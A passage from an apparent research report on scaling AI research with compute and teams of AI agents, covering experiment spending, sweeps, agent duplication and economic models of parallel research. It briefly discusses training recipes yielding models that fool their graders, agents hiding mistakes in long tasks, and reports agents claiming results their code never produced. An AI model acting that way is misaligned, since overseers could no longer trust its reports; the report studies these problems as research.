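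Fitting a curve helps because it lets a team keep the settings with the best predicted final score instead of the best current score. Khatri and colleagues used the first 8,000 GPU-hours of their ablations to predict the next 8,000 closely. But if a team can't trust the predictions until the halfway point, the sweep uses 3,321 units even if the team then drops all but one setting. That is about half as many as the full sweep uses, and far more than 297.

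### How much compute goes on experiments

Exploration seems to use much more of a laboratory's compute than the training runs that produce its released models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with about $500 million of that going to those runs. The rest paid for experiments, basic research, synthetic data and unreleased models, so experiments alone accounted for less than 90 percent of the total.

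The estimate has a wide margin of error. It draws on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed to investors, which included projections for the last quarter. OpenAI also spread its research spending over several years in its accounts, and Epoch AI assumed the period was two years. If it was three years, the total rises to $6 billion and the share spent on final runs falls from just under 10 percent to 8 percent.

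The cost of the largest final run, for GPT-4.5, is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimated that it used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Even at the high end of all three ranges, the run would have cost about $1.2 billion, or just under a quarter of the total. The finding that final runs took a minority of the money is therefore much more certain than the exact split.

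Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found the same pattern at two Chinese companies, using financial disclosures from 2024 and 2025. Final runs took about 23 percent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai, though the MiniMax figure depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model. Denain and Wu also warn that these are shares of spending. Experiments often leave GPUs idle between runs, while code is being fixed or after a job has failed, they note, so some of the exploration budget pays for idle time.

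More recent figures cover larger budgets but are less detailed. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, most of it for research and development (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). The company estimated that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute during one week in July (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*).

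These figures give a rough idea of how much compute safety researchers have. If the 6 percent also held for the first half of the year, safety work cost at least $267 million over those six months. At $3 per GPU-hour, that would buy about half a million GPU-hours a day, enough to repeat Li and colleagues' entire sweep every two days. The 6 percent comes from a single week, which may be unrepresentative, and safety work includes more than alignment experiments, but a leading laboratory's safety teams could clearly afford a large sweep.

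### If thinking were nearly free

In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine the opposite imbalance, with cheap thinking and limited compute. Each employee would be replaced by 30 AI copies that were equally skilled and thought 30 times as fast, while compute for experiments kept growing at its usual rate. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports their estimates, shown here as speed-ups:

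| Researcher | One major project | AI research overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 to 3 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | about 3.3 |
| 3 | 8 to 11, possibly far more | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.5 to 10 |
| 5 | no estimate | 3 to 10 |

The ranges in the last column are mostly due to researchers giving different estimates for different lengths of time. Researcher 4, for example, thought that three years of progress might take about four months, but that ten years of progress would take three or four years.

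These speed-ups of 2 to 20 times are all far below the 900-fold increase in thinking. Most of the researchers said the main limit would be the time experiments take to run. By Amdahl's formula, the speed-ups would mean that 5 to 50 percent of the original time goes on things that extra thinking can't shorten.

That limit combines a shortage of compute with the time each experiment takes. One researcher described a backlog of experiments waiting for compute. More GPUs would clear the backlog, but each experiment would still take just as long to run.

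The researchers disagreed most about how much compute better thinking could save. Their estimates of the gain from running experiments at the smallest useful scale ranged from 5 percent to tenfold, and those for better allocation of people and machines ranged from almost nothing to a hundredfold. Because only five people were interviewed, all recruited through the interviewers' own contacts, the spread is more informative than any average. The interviews also predate AI agents that can run long experiments on their own, so the researchers were guessing about something that laboratories can now partly measure.

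### Do small-scale improvements hold at large scale?

Proxy experiments are useful only if their results carry over to larger models. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that the most valuable improvements often don't show up at small scale. For example, multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, seemed to offer little when researchers tested it on small models in 2019 but became important as models grew.

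Josephson's team reviewed past improvements and tested several on a model with 165 million weights. Together, three improvements that work at any scale cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of about 3.5. Josephson credits the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale. On this account, improvements that depend on large scale make up perhaps 99 percent of the total historical gain.

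Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI could improve, objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. He also points out that algorithms have kept improving at the same pace even though few laboratories can afford runs at the largest scale. Josephson replies that what leading laboratories call a small experiment may now use hundreds of top-end GPUs, enough to reveal many improvements that need scale.

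The 99 percent figure is weak evidence for a general rule, because nearly all the scale-dependent improvements Josephson found were the transformer and its derivatives. The team also tested only one model size, so it couldn't measure how gains change with scale. Both sides could still be right if "small" means a few hundred GPUs. A laboratory could then find most improvements with many medium-sized runs, while a university with eight GPUs would miss some of the best.

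The optimizer study found the opposite problem, with gains that shrank as models grew. Its fitted curves predict that Muon, one of the best optimizers on small models, would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights. Overrating an idea in a small test is easier to correct than wrongly rejecting one, because a test on a larger model will expose the mistake, whereas a rejected idea may never get a larger test.

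One researcher in the Forethought interviews suggested that reinforcement learning from human feedback, an alignment method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, might not have improved GPT-2, although it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4. If so, a laboratory that screened alignment methods only on models like GPT-2 could have rejected one of the most widely used.

A team can guard against both mistakes by testing each method at three or four sizes and looking at the trend. The tests can all run at once, so this takes more compute but little extra time. The team will still miss a method that only begins to work above the largest size tested.

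### Applying this to alignment

The studies by Li, Wen, Khatri and their colleagues had three advantages. The researchers could list the options in advance, they had a score they trusted and could compute easily, and they could check whether results from small runs held in larger ones. Alignment questions vary in how many of these advantages they offer.

| Question | Options listed in advance | Cheap, trusted score | Results extrapolate |
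|---|---|---|---|
| How much polite disagreement should training examples contain? | Yes | Mostly | Probably, to somewhat larger models |
| Which change to training stops an agent from hiding mistakes in three-day tasks? | Partly | Trusted, but expensive | Unknown |
| Which training method keeps a model honest about work that nobody can check? | Partly | No | Unknown |

The sycophancy question suits a sweep well. A team could test ten shares of polite disagreement in the training data, five learning rates and three model sizes in a single round of 150 runs. The score would need to cover both users who are right and users who are wrong. Comparing the three sizes would show whether the best share changes as models grow.

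For hidden mistakes, the team can get a trustworthy score by planting errors in the task and checking whether the agent reports them. Each score needs a three-day run, though, because the behaviour may not appear until the third day. Successive halving doesn't help, since first-day scores would be almost no guide to third-day scores. If the team compares 81 possible fixes and needs 900 runs for each, that makes 72,900 three-day runs. On one GPU each, they would take about 5.2 million GPU-hours, more than five times Li and colleagues' sweep. If all the runs happened in parallel, the team could still find a fix in three days, provided that one of the 81 works.

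The third question is much harder because, as Hubinger points out, researchers have no correct answers to score against once people can't follow a model's work. As a substitute, they can have a weak supervisor oversee a stronger model on problems whose answers the researchers know. They can score methods reliably on these problems, but they then have to assume that the winning method will also work where nobody knows the answers.

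If the score is flawed, a larger sweep can lead the team to pick a worse recipe. Suppose one training recipe in a hundred produces a model that fools its graders, and such a recipe always gets the highest score. A sweep of ten recipes has about a 10 percent chance of including one, while a sweep of a thousand almost certainly includes one, and the team will pick it. A separate final test would catch the problem if its graders were harder to fool, but for work that nobody can check, the team may not have such graders.

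## Duplicated work and coordination in teams of AI researchers

Suppose ten AI agents each have a day to test one idea for making a model flatter people less, and there are 20 plausible ideas, all ready to test. If each agent picks an idea at random without telling the others, they will test only about eight different ideas on average, because some agents will pick the same one. Real agents would probably test fewer, since they don't pick at random. If each has a 50 percent chance of picking the most obvious idea, they will test about 5.5 on average.

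Duplication means that two researchers spend effort learning the same thing. Repeating a noisy experiment on purpose doesn't count, because the second run adds information. The researchers could avoid duplication by dividing up the ideas beforehand, but then one of them has to write the list, and the rest have to read it and keep it up to date. Coordination like this takes time and compute away from experiments, and it can also do harm, such as sending the whole team after the same bad lead. The overhead can grow quickly with the size of the team. If every researcher reads a daily report from every other, a team of ten reads 90 reports a day and a team of a hundred reads 9,900.

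Both problems would remain even if no step had to wait for another. The serial fraction in the example is zero, so Amdahl's law predicts a tenfold speed-up, but the team produces only five to eight days' worth of results in one day.

How good a team looks also depends on what it is compared with. Comparing ten agents working for a day with one agent working for a day holds calendar time fixed and shows how much better the result is at a deadline, for ten times the money. Comparing the ten agents with one agent working for ten days holds cost fixed instead. If the first comparison ends in a tie, the other nine agents added nothing. A tie in the second is a good outcome for a laboratory facing a deadline, because the team got the same result for the same money in a tenth of the time.

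### One agent with sixteen GPUs

In March 2026, SkyPilot, which makes software for launching jobs on computing clusters, published a test in which it gave a single coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, 16 GPUs for eight hours. The agent's task was to improve the training of a small language model through five-minute runs. It submitted about 910 experiments, of which about 700 gave valid results, and the model's prediction error fell from 1.003 to 0.974 bits per byte of text. Gao and colleagues later timed the same task on one, two and four GPUs.

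SkyPilot estimates that one GPU would have needed about 72 hours to reach the same result, so the 16 GPUs were nine times as fast. They used 128 GPU-hours instead of 72, about 1.8 times as much compute.

The 72 hours come from a simulation, though. One GPU gets through about ten experiments an hour and the cluster got through about 90, so the simulated agent seems to have run the same experiments at a ninth of the pace. A real agent with one GPU would have chosen each experiment after seeing the last result, so it might have needed far fewer than 700, or it might have got stuck and never reached 0.974. The ninefold figure fairly measures how many more experiments finish in an hour, but it is only a guess about how much faster the research went. SkyPilot also has a commercial interest in the result.

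The extra GPUs changed how the agent searched. An agent with one GPU usually tunes one setting at a time, but this agent had 16 and ran grids of 10 to 13 experiments per round. A grid can reveal two changes that hurt separately but help together, which an agent testing one change at a time would reject. It can also show a trend. When the agent tried six model widths in one round, it saw that wider models did better, and width mattered more than any other single setting. SkyPilot suspects that an agent with one GPU might have tried one slightly wider model, seen no gain and dropped the idea.

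Most of the gain came from the first 200 or so experiments, which cut the error by 0.022. The next 220 cut it by 0.004, the 280 after that by 0.003 in total, and the last 210 by almost nothing. The gains of 0.004 and 0.003 are a little doubtful because the cluster had two kinds of chip, and identical settings scored about 0.005 better on the faster kind, which fits more training into five minutes. The agent discovered this itself and began screening ideas on the 13 slower chips and confirming the best two or three on the three faster ones.

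### Several agents with the same idea

A single agent chose every experiment in that test, so no two researchers could duplicate each other's work. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examined the logs of CORAL, an earlier system in which four agents pick their own experiments and share notes. The agents' task was to rewrite, in assembly language, a program that reads XML files.

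Agent A changed the program to reject one kind of invalid file, which raised the best score, and Agent B switched to A's version. Both then chose the same next feature and submitted nearly identical code two minutes apart, for the same score. Both noticed the overlap, then wrote down the same next target. B posted a note claiming it, but A had last checked the notes before B posted it, so both agents built the feature, and A submitted it first. The agents duplicated both features within 13 minutes.

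CORAL logged both of B's repeats as improvements because it compared each one with the version B had started from. Counting the improvements in that log would overestimate how much the team had learned.

In Zhang and colleagues' system, an agent called the Advisor reads a summary of all the results and assigns a specific experiment to each of the other agents, called Workers. Every agent starts each turn with an empty conversation, and ordinary software keeps the records. In one run, the Advisor proposed three different tasks, but the researchers withheld them from the Workers. All three Workers then added the same text-decoding feature to the same code, and none improved the score. Workers in the other two runs also converged on that feature.

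In all four comparisons, withholding the assignments cut the team's average progress over the next 100 million tokens, by 10 to 84 percent. Zhang and colleagues warn that they can't tell from their logs how often agents repeat each other's work, so duplication may explain only part of the loss. The Advisor used at most about half a percent of the tokens and accounted for 1.2 to 2.3 percent of the cost. The coordinating agent in a rival system used 8 to 11 percent of the tokens, largely because it kept rereading its own long conversation.

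In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues also measured how much time extra agents save when the total number of tokens is fixed, comparing teams of 1, 3, 7 and 15 Workers. The tasks were four large software projects and the kernel problem, an exercise published by Anthropic in which the goal is to write a program that takes as few clock cycles as possible on a simulated processor.

| Workers | Kernel: final cycles (fewer is better) | Kernel: hours | Software: mean final score | Software: mean hours |
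|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,109 | 98.1 | 41.2 | 62.1 |
| 3 | 1,112 | 39.0 | 50.4 | 22.6 |
| 7 | 1,113 | 18.3 | 44.5 | 14.4 |
| 15 | 1,107 | 14.8 | 46.1 | 8.5 |

On the kernel, 15 Workers matched one Worker's result using the same number of tokens in less than a sixth of the time. Seven Workers were enough to get most of the time saving. The result depends on having enough tokens. After a quarter of the budget, a single Worker had cut the kernel to 1,151 cycles, while seven had cut it only to 1,488 and 15 to 1,325.

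The software scores are harder to interpret. Fifteen Workers scored higher than one on two of the four projects and lower on the other two. On one project, the scores for 1, 3, 7 and 15 Workers were 14.8, 45.2, 18.1 and 38.1, which looks much more like luck than a trend. Nearly all of these figures come from single runs, but the time savings are large enough to trust despite that.

### Three laboratories and one

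Automated laboratories can also share their work by writing papers and reading one another's. In *AgentRxiv*, Schmidgall and Moor (2025) set up laboratories of AI agents that review the literature, run experiments and write up the results. The agents searched for prompting methods that would raise a small language model's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems above its initial 70.2 percent.

One laboratory took 50.6 hours and $92 to write 40 papers, and reached 78.2 percent accuracy. Three laboratories that could read each other's papers as soon as they appeared wrote 120 and reached 79.8 percent. The slowest of the three took 64 hours, and together they cost $279.60. In roughly the same calendar time, the 80 extra papers raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, or eight more correct answers.

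Part of that may be luck, because Schmidgall and Moor report the best score on the same 500 problems, and 120 attempts are more likely than 40 to produce a lucky one. They acknowledge that the laboratories sometimes tested similar ideas before they could see each other's results.

Three laboratories appear much faster than one, reaching 76.2 percent after seven papers, while the single laboratory needed 23. The seven is probably a count per laboratory, which would mean the three had written about 21 papers in total. In that case, they reached 76.2 percent roughly three times sooner for about the same money, and lost little work to duplication until the easy improvements had run out.

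The dollar figures don't include the coordination work of checking the agents' results by hand. The agents sometimes reported results that their code had never produced, so people checked the code and output before reporting an accuracy. Three times as many papers require up to three times as much checking.

### Why four agents can beat one for the same money

*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent, four agents working separately, and a team of four that could see each other's solutions and periodically started afresh. Each setup had the same total budget, $20 or $40 depending on the task. The tasks were two programming puzzles, the kernel problem, and the language-model training task from SkyPilot's test. The table shows the average of three runs.

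| Task | One agent | Four separate agents | Team of four with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle puzzle (thousands of points) | 795 | 964 | 1,103 |
| Route puzzle (points) | 64.0 | 70.2 | 80.8 |
| Kernel (cycles, fewer is better) | 1,426 | 1,220 | 1,097 |
| Language model (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.961 |

Four separate agents beat one agent on three tasks and tied with it on the language model task. Each of the four had a quarter of the single agent's budget, so if agents spend at a similar rate, the four also finished in about a quarter of the time. By that estimate, they matched the single agent on the language model task about four times as fast, for the same total budget.

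An agent with the whole budget does worse than the best of four agents with a quarter each because an agent gets less adventurous as its session (the record of its conversation and past attempts) grows. On the rectangle puzzle, the team's typical edit shrank from about 150 lines of code to 30 before the first restart, and its reasoning shrank from 28,000 tokens to 7,000. On the kernel, single agents spent two-thirds of their money on turns that produced no new program. In almost all of these turns, the agent declared that it could get no further. One agent declared this at 1,710 cycles, but the best team later reached 1,077 on the same task.

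Separate agents also stall, but later. Over the second half of the budget, their score on the rectangle puzzle rose by only 1.2 percent. Tan and colleagues address this by restarting the team three times in each run. At each restart, their software deletes every session and every solution except the best one, and four new agents start from that solution. On the rectangle puzzle, the team's score rose by 11.2 percent in the round after the first restart, 4.8 percent after the second and 1.7 percent after the third. Across all the tasks, 32 of 36 restarts led to a new best solution within the next round.

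The team in the table both shared and restarted, so the table can't show which of the two helped. A second experiment on the rectangle puzzle isolates the effect of restarting. Each agent made 30 more attempts from the same stalled position, either in its old session or after a restart.

| | Gain if they continue | Gain after a restart |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| Four separate agents | 1.9% | 7.0% |
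| Team of four | 1.4% | 9.2% |

Restarting helped all three groups and cost a little more than half as much as not restarting, because short sessions are cheaper to process. The team's 9.2 percent gain varied so much across three runs (a standard deviation of 6.9) that its apparent advantage over the separate agents may be due to chance.

Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, found much the same thing on 13 tasks. Each long run tended to settle into one family of similar solutions, which they call an idea basin, and to spend the rest of its budget refining it. Eight runs of the same agent on one task finished with scores from 68 to 100. Their method starts four agents and lets only the best continue. At one-third and two-thirds of the budget, it gives a copy of that agent's files to each of four agents with empty conversations, and again keeps only the best.

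| Same total spending | Average score (scaled from 0 to 1) | Approximate calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| One long run | 0.47 | 100% |
| Best of four separate runs | 0.54 | 25% |
| Fork-and-flush | 0.78 | 46% |

The times in the table assume that every agent spends at a steady rate. In each of the three forks, four agents each spend about 6 percent of the budget, so the forks use 72 percent of the money in 18 percent of the time one long run takes. The leading agent then spends the other 28 percent alone. Fork-and-flush is therefore slower than four separate runs but performs much better, and it is both faster and better than one long run. On the 11 cheaper tasks, the average score rose from 0.45 to 0.57 with copying alone, to 0.55 with clearing the conversation alone, and to 0.71 with both.

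Splitting the budget doesn't always improve results. On a codebreaking task, one long run beat both of the other methods. On the rectangle puzzle, Tan and colleagues found a clear advantage for four separate agents, but Cai and colleagues found that a single run did slightly better on average. The second study used a different model and a larger budget, and scores varied a lot between runs, so neither result is conclusive.

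*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) offers a way to reconcile such results. It measured sessions of up to 100 million tokens and found a point beyond which starting another independent session gains more per token than extending the current one. A token budget too small to reach this point is better used on one agent, but with a larger budget, working in parallel saves both time and money.

Duplication also depends on how hard the task is. Cai and colleagues gave three models logic puzzles with between 10 and 100,000 variables. Runs of the same model differed most when the model achieved about half of what a good conventional solver could. On very easy puzzles all the runs found the same answer, and on very hard ones they all failed in the same way, so additional runs mostly duplicated the first.

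### What sharing gains and what it costs

Separate agents waste effort because none can build on what another has found. Suppose a task has five steps, and an agent has a 30 percent chance of finding each one. An agent working alone finds all five with probability 0.3^5, or about 0.24 percent, so at least one of five separate agents succeeds about 1.2 percent of the time. If the five agents share each step as soon as one finds it, they find any given step with probability 1 − 0.7^5, or 83 percent, and all five steps 40 percent of the time. Matching that would take about 210 separate agents.

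Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, compared teams of agents that share information with agents working separately on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with no instructions. They deliberately used a model that could barely play the games. On average, a team of three sharing agents solved as many games as 13 separate agents, and a team of five solved as many as 33. The model failed one game in all 64 solo attempts, but teams of five solved it 65 percent of the time. These averages rest on very few games, since teams of five ever solved only four of the 25.

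Sharing discoveries adds overhead, and separate agents were ahead until each agent had produced about 400,000 tokens. Agents also need a way to tell which of each other's discoveries are real. On a set of programming tasks where agents couldn't reliably rank unfinished solutions, two sharing agents did no better than two separate ones. Alignment questions that lack a trusted score would have the same problem.

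The other drawback of sharing is that it makes agents' proposals more alike. *The Interaction Tax* (Ann, Liu and Tan, 2026) studied small teams of agents on 11 optimization problems. After agents had read each other's complete solutions once, the average distance between their proposals fell from 0.315 to 0.229. An agent assigned to combine several proposals usually copied the best one. Reading each other's work tended to help teams made up of one model, which started out similar, and to hurt teams that mixed Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini. These effects were small, and most of the measured benefit from mixing models came from a single problem. Ann and colleagues suggest sharing only scores, short descriptions or reasons for failure, which might preserve more variety, but they haven't tested this.

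Another way to preserve variety is to give the agents different roles. In *AREAL-RSI*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) had four agents speed up GPU programs, with one hour of work per agent in every arrangement. Agents that shared results produced faster programs than agents working separately in five of seven comparisons, and slower ones in the other two, by 13 and 31 percent. Both slower results came from the weaker of the two models used. Agents that shared results and also had different research roles did best in all seven comparisons. Their programs took 2 to 28 percent less time to run than those from separate agents. Zhou and colleagues ran each comparison once and didn't equalise compute, so the results are evidence about what a team can do by a deadline, but little evidence about value for money. They also didn't test roles without sharing.

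A laboratory can get some of both benefits by dividing its agents into several small teams. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of organizing 100 agents that each worked for 12 hours, so every arrangement had the same cost and calendar time. Ten teams of ten, with a shared forum inside each team and no contact between teams, beat 100 separate agents on 10 of 12 tasks. They also beat a single team of 100 by 8 to 30 percent on all four tasks that included that comparison.

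If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N independent attempts has an expected score of

μ + σa_N

where a_N is about 1.5 for ten attempts and 2.5 for a hundred. On one task, classifying the points in a network, a single agent averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 82. A team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92. Having ten times fewer attempts costs the teams little because a_N grows so slowly. One team of 100 gets a single attempt, which is worth it only if its average is far higher, and on all four tasks the average fell as the team grew from 64 agents to 100. The formula correctly predicted whether small teams would beat separate agents on 9 of the 12 tasks. It does badly where scores are far from a bell curve.

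Small teams can also replace long sessions. On the network task, letting one agent work for 12 hours instead of six raised its average score by only 0.7 points. Two agents sharing notes for six hours cost the same as one agent working for 12, but averaged 5.4 points more than one agent working for six.

Wang and colleagues also found that teams did worse when one agent assigned the work. This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues' results with their Advisor, but the two experiments had different baselines. Wang's agents had a forum where they could see what the others were doing, so a manager had less duplication to prevent. Zhang's Workers couldn't see each other's work, so without the Advisor they couldn't tell when two of them were writing the same feature.

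## Economic estimates of what many researchers at once achieve

The largest team in those experiments had 100 agents, but leading AI companies may soon be able to run far more. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI systems can do expert-level research at running costs like today's, a single company's computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. Nobody has measured a research team of that size, so forecasts of what it would achieve rely on formulas from economics.

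### The parallelization exponent

Economists often assume that N times as many researchers produce N^λ times as much research per unit of time, where λ (lambda) is the parallelization exponent. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the output. With a hundred times as many researchers, output is 25 times as high if λ is 0.7 and 6.3 times as high if λ is 0.4. For the same hundredfold increase, Amdahl's law with a serial fraction of 20 percent gives 4.8 times the output.

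| Researchers | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.4 | Amdahl's law, 20 percent serial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 5.0 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| 100 times | 25 | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 times | 126 | 16 | 4.98 |
| 1,000,000 times | 15,800 | 251 | 5.0 |

The last two columns are close at a hundred times the researchers but far apart at a million. Under the power law, each doubling of the team multiplies output by the same factor (1.32 when λ is 0.4), so output has no ceiling. Under Amdahl's law, the serial steps limit the speed-up to a factor of 5.

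Amdahl's law and a power law are easy to confuse when the only data come from small teams. Suppose a project follows Amdahl's law with a maximum speed-up of 5. Ten researchers would be 3.6 times as fast as one, which suggests a λ of about 0.55. A power law with that exponent predicts a speed-up of about 2,000 for a million researchers, when the true figure is 5.

The exponent comes from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Epoch AI, in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, writes it as

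(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency of the technology, E is research effort, and θ is a constant. The left-hand side is the growth rate of A. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the technology improves. If effort stays constant over time, the time needed to raise A from a given level to another is proportional to 1/E^λ, so N times the effort also speeds up the work by a factor of N^λ in calendar time. With a hundred times the effort, ten years of work would take about five months if λ is 0.7 and 19 months if it is 0.4.

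Past growth rates can be used to estimate the ratio λ/β, known as r, but they reveal little about λ by itself. When A grows at a steady rate, the right-hand side of the equation has to stay constant, which requires A to grow λ/β times as fast as E. An r of 1.2 is therefore consistent with a λ of 0.7 and a β of 0.58, or with a λ of 0.4 and a β of 0.33. Both pairs fit past growth equally well, but the predicted effect of a sudden hundredfold increase in researchers is about four times as large with the first pair as with the second.

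Direct evidence on λ is thin. A 2020 meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves found fairly strong diminishing returns to putting more resources into research at once. People who forecast AI progress have argued for values between about 0.2 and 0.55, while admitting that little evidence supports any of them. If λ is 0.4, 1,000 researchers achieve as much as one researcher working 16 times as fast, which is hard to believe of a company like OpenAI. But the same λ also means that 1,000 researchers achieve as much as 100 working 2.5 times as fast, which seems about right. λ may therefore be lower for large teams than for small ones. Zhang and colleagues' timings on the kernel problem fit that pattern. They imply a λ of about 0.86 between one and seven agents but only 0.28 between seven and fifteen, though each figure rests on single runs.

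An exponent estimated from people may also be wrong for AI agents. A growing field of human researchers has to recruit less able people, which lowers the measured exponent, whereas the millionth copy of a model is as able as the first. But the copies share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

### Trammell's ceiling

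Trammell argues that the power law breaks down for very large numbers of researchers, whatever the value of λ. In Trammell's example, a robot factory wants to make its robots more cheaply. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, implement them and test them, probably several times over. Yet the power law implies that if 100 engineers could double productivity in a year and λ is 0.7, about 550 million engineers could do it in ten minutes.

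In Trammell's alternative, effective research is limited by whichever is scarcer, raw research effort or the "parallelization technology" needed to divide that effort, coordinate it and combine the results. Examples of this technology would include an accurate simulator of the production line, which would let engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If the current tools can make use of at most 500 agents, adding another 500 does not increase effective research.

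Better tools raise the ceiling, but developing them is also research and has a ceiling of its own. Trammell thinks these tools have historically improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers was usually the bigger problem. Automation could reverse that by making researchers plentiful very quickly. It would also bring a large one-time improvement in coordination, because new agents can start with identical knowledge and share their code and experiment logs without years of training. What happens afterwards depends on how fast the ceiling keeps rising:

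- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the ceiling makes no difference and the standard forecasts stand.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than the technology under study, progress still explodes, only later.
- If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

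Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and no other bottleneck emerged, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. They stress that the data are limited, and they list the difficulty of parallelizing valuable research among the frictions that could slow this acceleration. On Trammell's account, an r below 1 would still rule out an explosion from research on fixed inputs, but an r above 1 doesn't show that one would happen, because nobody knows how fast the ceiling would rise.

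Trammell proposes giving increasingly large populations of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for the same length of time. Every population starts with equally hard ideas to find, so any shortfall comes from working in parallel and not from the problem getting harder. The experimenters would look for the point where extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way, then improve the coordination tools and see how far that point moves. Wang and colleagues have in effect done the first half of this experiment, and found that the average score fell when team size rose from 64 to 100 agents.

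Trammell's *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, the paper behind the argument, also proposes a method that takes fewer resources, which is to study past improvements to the same training problem. If each improvement works about as well without the others, researchers could have found them all at the same time, but if many are useful only in combination, they probably had to be found one after another.

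### Three imaginary companies

A thought experiment from 2025 approaches the question from the other end, by asking how much a company would lose if it had less time. It compares three imaginary AI companies that use the same total amount of compute over very different periods. (An H100 is an Nvidia GPU.)

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
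| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Nobody above the median | The usual mix | All world-class |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp represents a real company whose researchers are 200,000 AI copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, so each gets 50 years of working time in a calendar year. The proposers guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved in its week. They argue that gaining that much labour should speed up progress by a similar factor to the one by which losing it slows progress. They conclude that AutomatedCorp should progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and their best guess is 20 times.

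One objection is that the step up to AutomatedCorp could matter less than the step up to NormalCorp, because extra labour could be worth little once a company already has plenty. The proposers reply by imagining aliens who think 50 times as slowly as people and have only median researchers. To these aliens, the step up to NormalCorp would look the way the step up to AutomatedCorp looks to us, so they could make the same objection. It is no stronger for us than for them unless something shows that returns to labour fall off at about the human level.

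A commenter objected that SlowCorp's failure reflects its habits more than its resources. SlowCorp has 625,000 H100s per researcher but no established way to use them. It can't do a normal pre-training run, since these take longer than a week. But if companies had always had huge computers and very little time, they would have learned to train in a day with far more parallel runs, and automated their sweeps much earlier. The commenter thought a SlowCorp with that history would still be slower than a real company, but nobody can say by how much.

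SlowCorp is closely relevant to this report because it fits a year of GPU-hours into a week. If the commenter is right, the value of a sudden large compute budget depends a lot on whether the laboratory has already built the tools to run experiments in parallel. A laboratory that plans to spend heavily just before a deadline would benefit from practising first.

Another commenter thought a speed-up of ten was more likely than 20, because a thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times each. The reply was that AutomatedCorp's workers also think 50 times as fast. Even if λ is 0.4, having 50 times as many of them is worth about as much as a further fivefold increase in speed. A third suggestion was to model research as a tree of dependent discoveries and compare its width with its depth. People expect more speed-up the wider they think the tree is relative to its depth, so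 much of the disagreement may come from different guesses about its shape.

### Replacing compute with researchers, and researchers with compute

The thought experiment holds total compute fixed, so its answer depends on how far extra thinking can make up for a lack of experiments. Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the sceptic's case. Machine learning is empirical, so past a certain point, adding AI systems to write code for experiments doesn't help if there is no compute to run them. Ideas also get harder to find, so researchers will need more experiments over time. The usual reply is that better researchers choose and design their experiments well, so they need fewer and smaller ones.

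Economists describe the issue with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can take the place of another. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that wants the same research at the lowest cost will use σ percent more compute per researcher. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and below 1, they are complements. At zero, the laboratory needs them in fixed proportions, as a taxi firm needs one driver per car. The standard formula for combining compute K and labour L is

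F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where γ is the weight on compute. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), known as Cobb–Douglas. The table shows how much research effort F rises if labour grows, compute stays fixed and γ is 0.5.

| σ | 100 times the labour | 1,000,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

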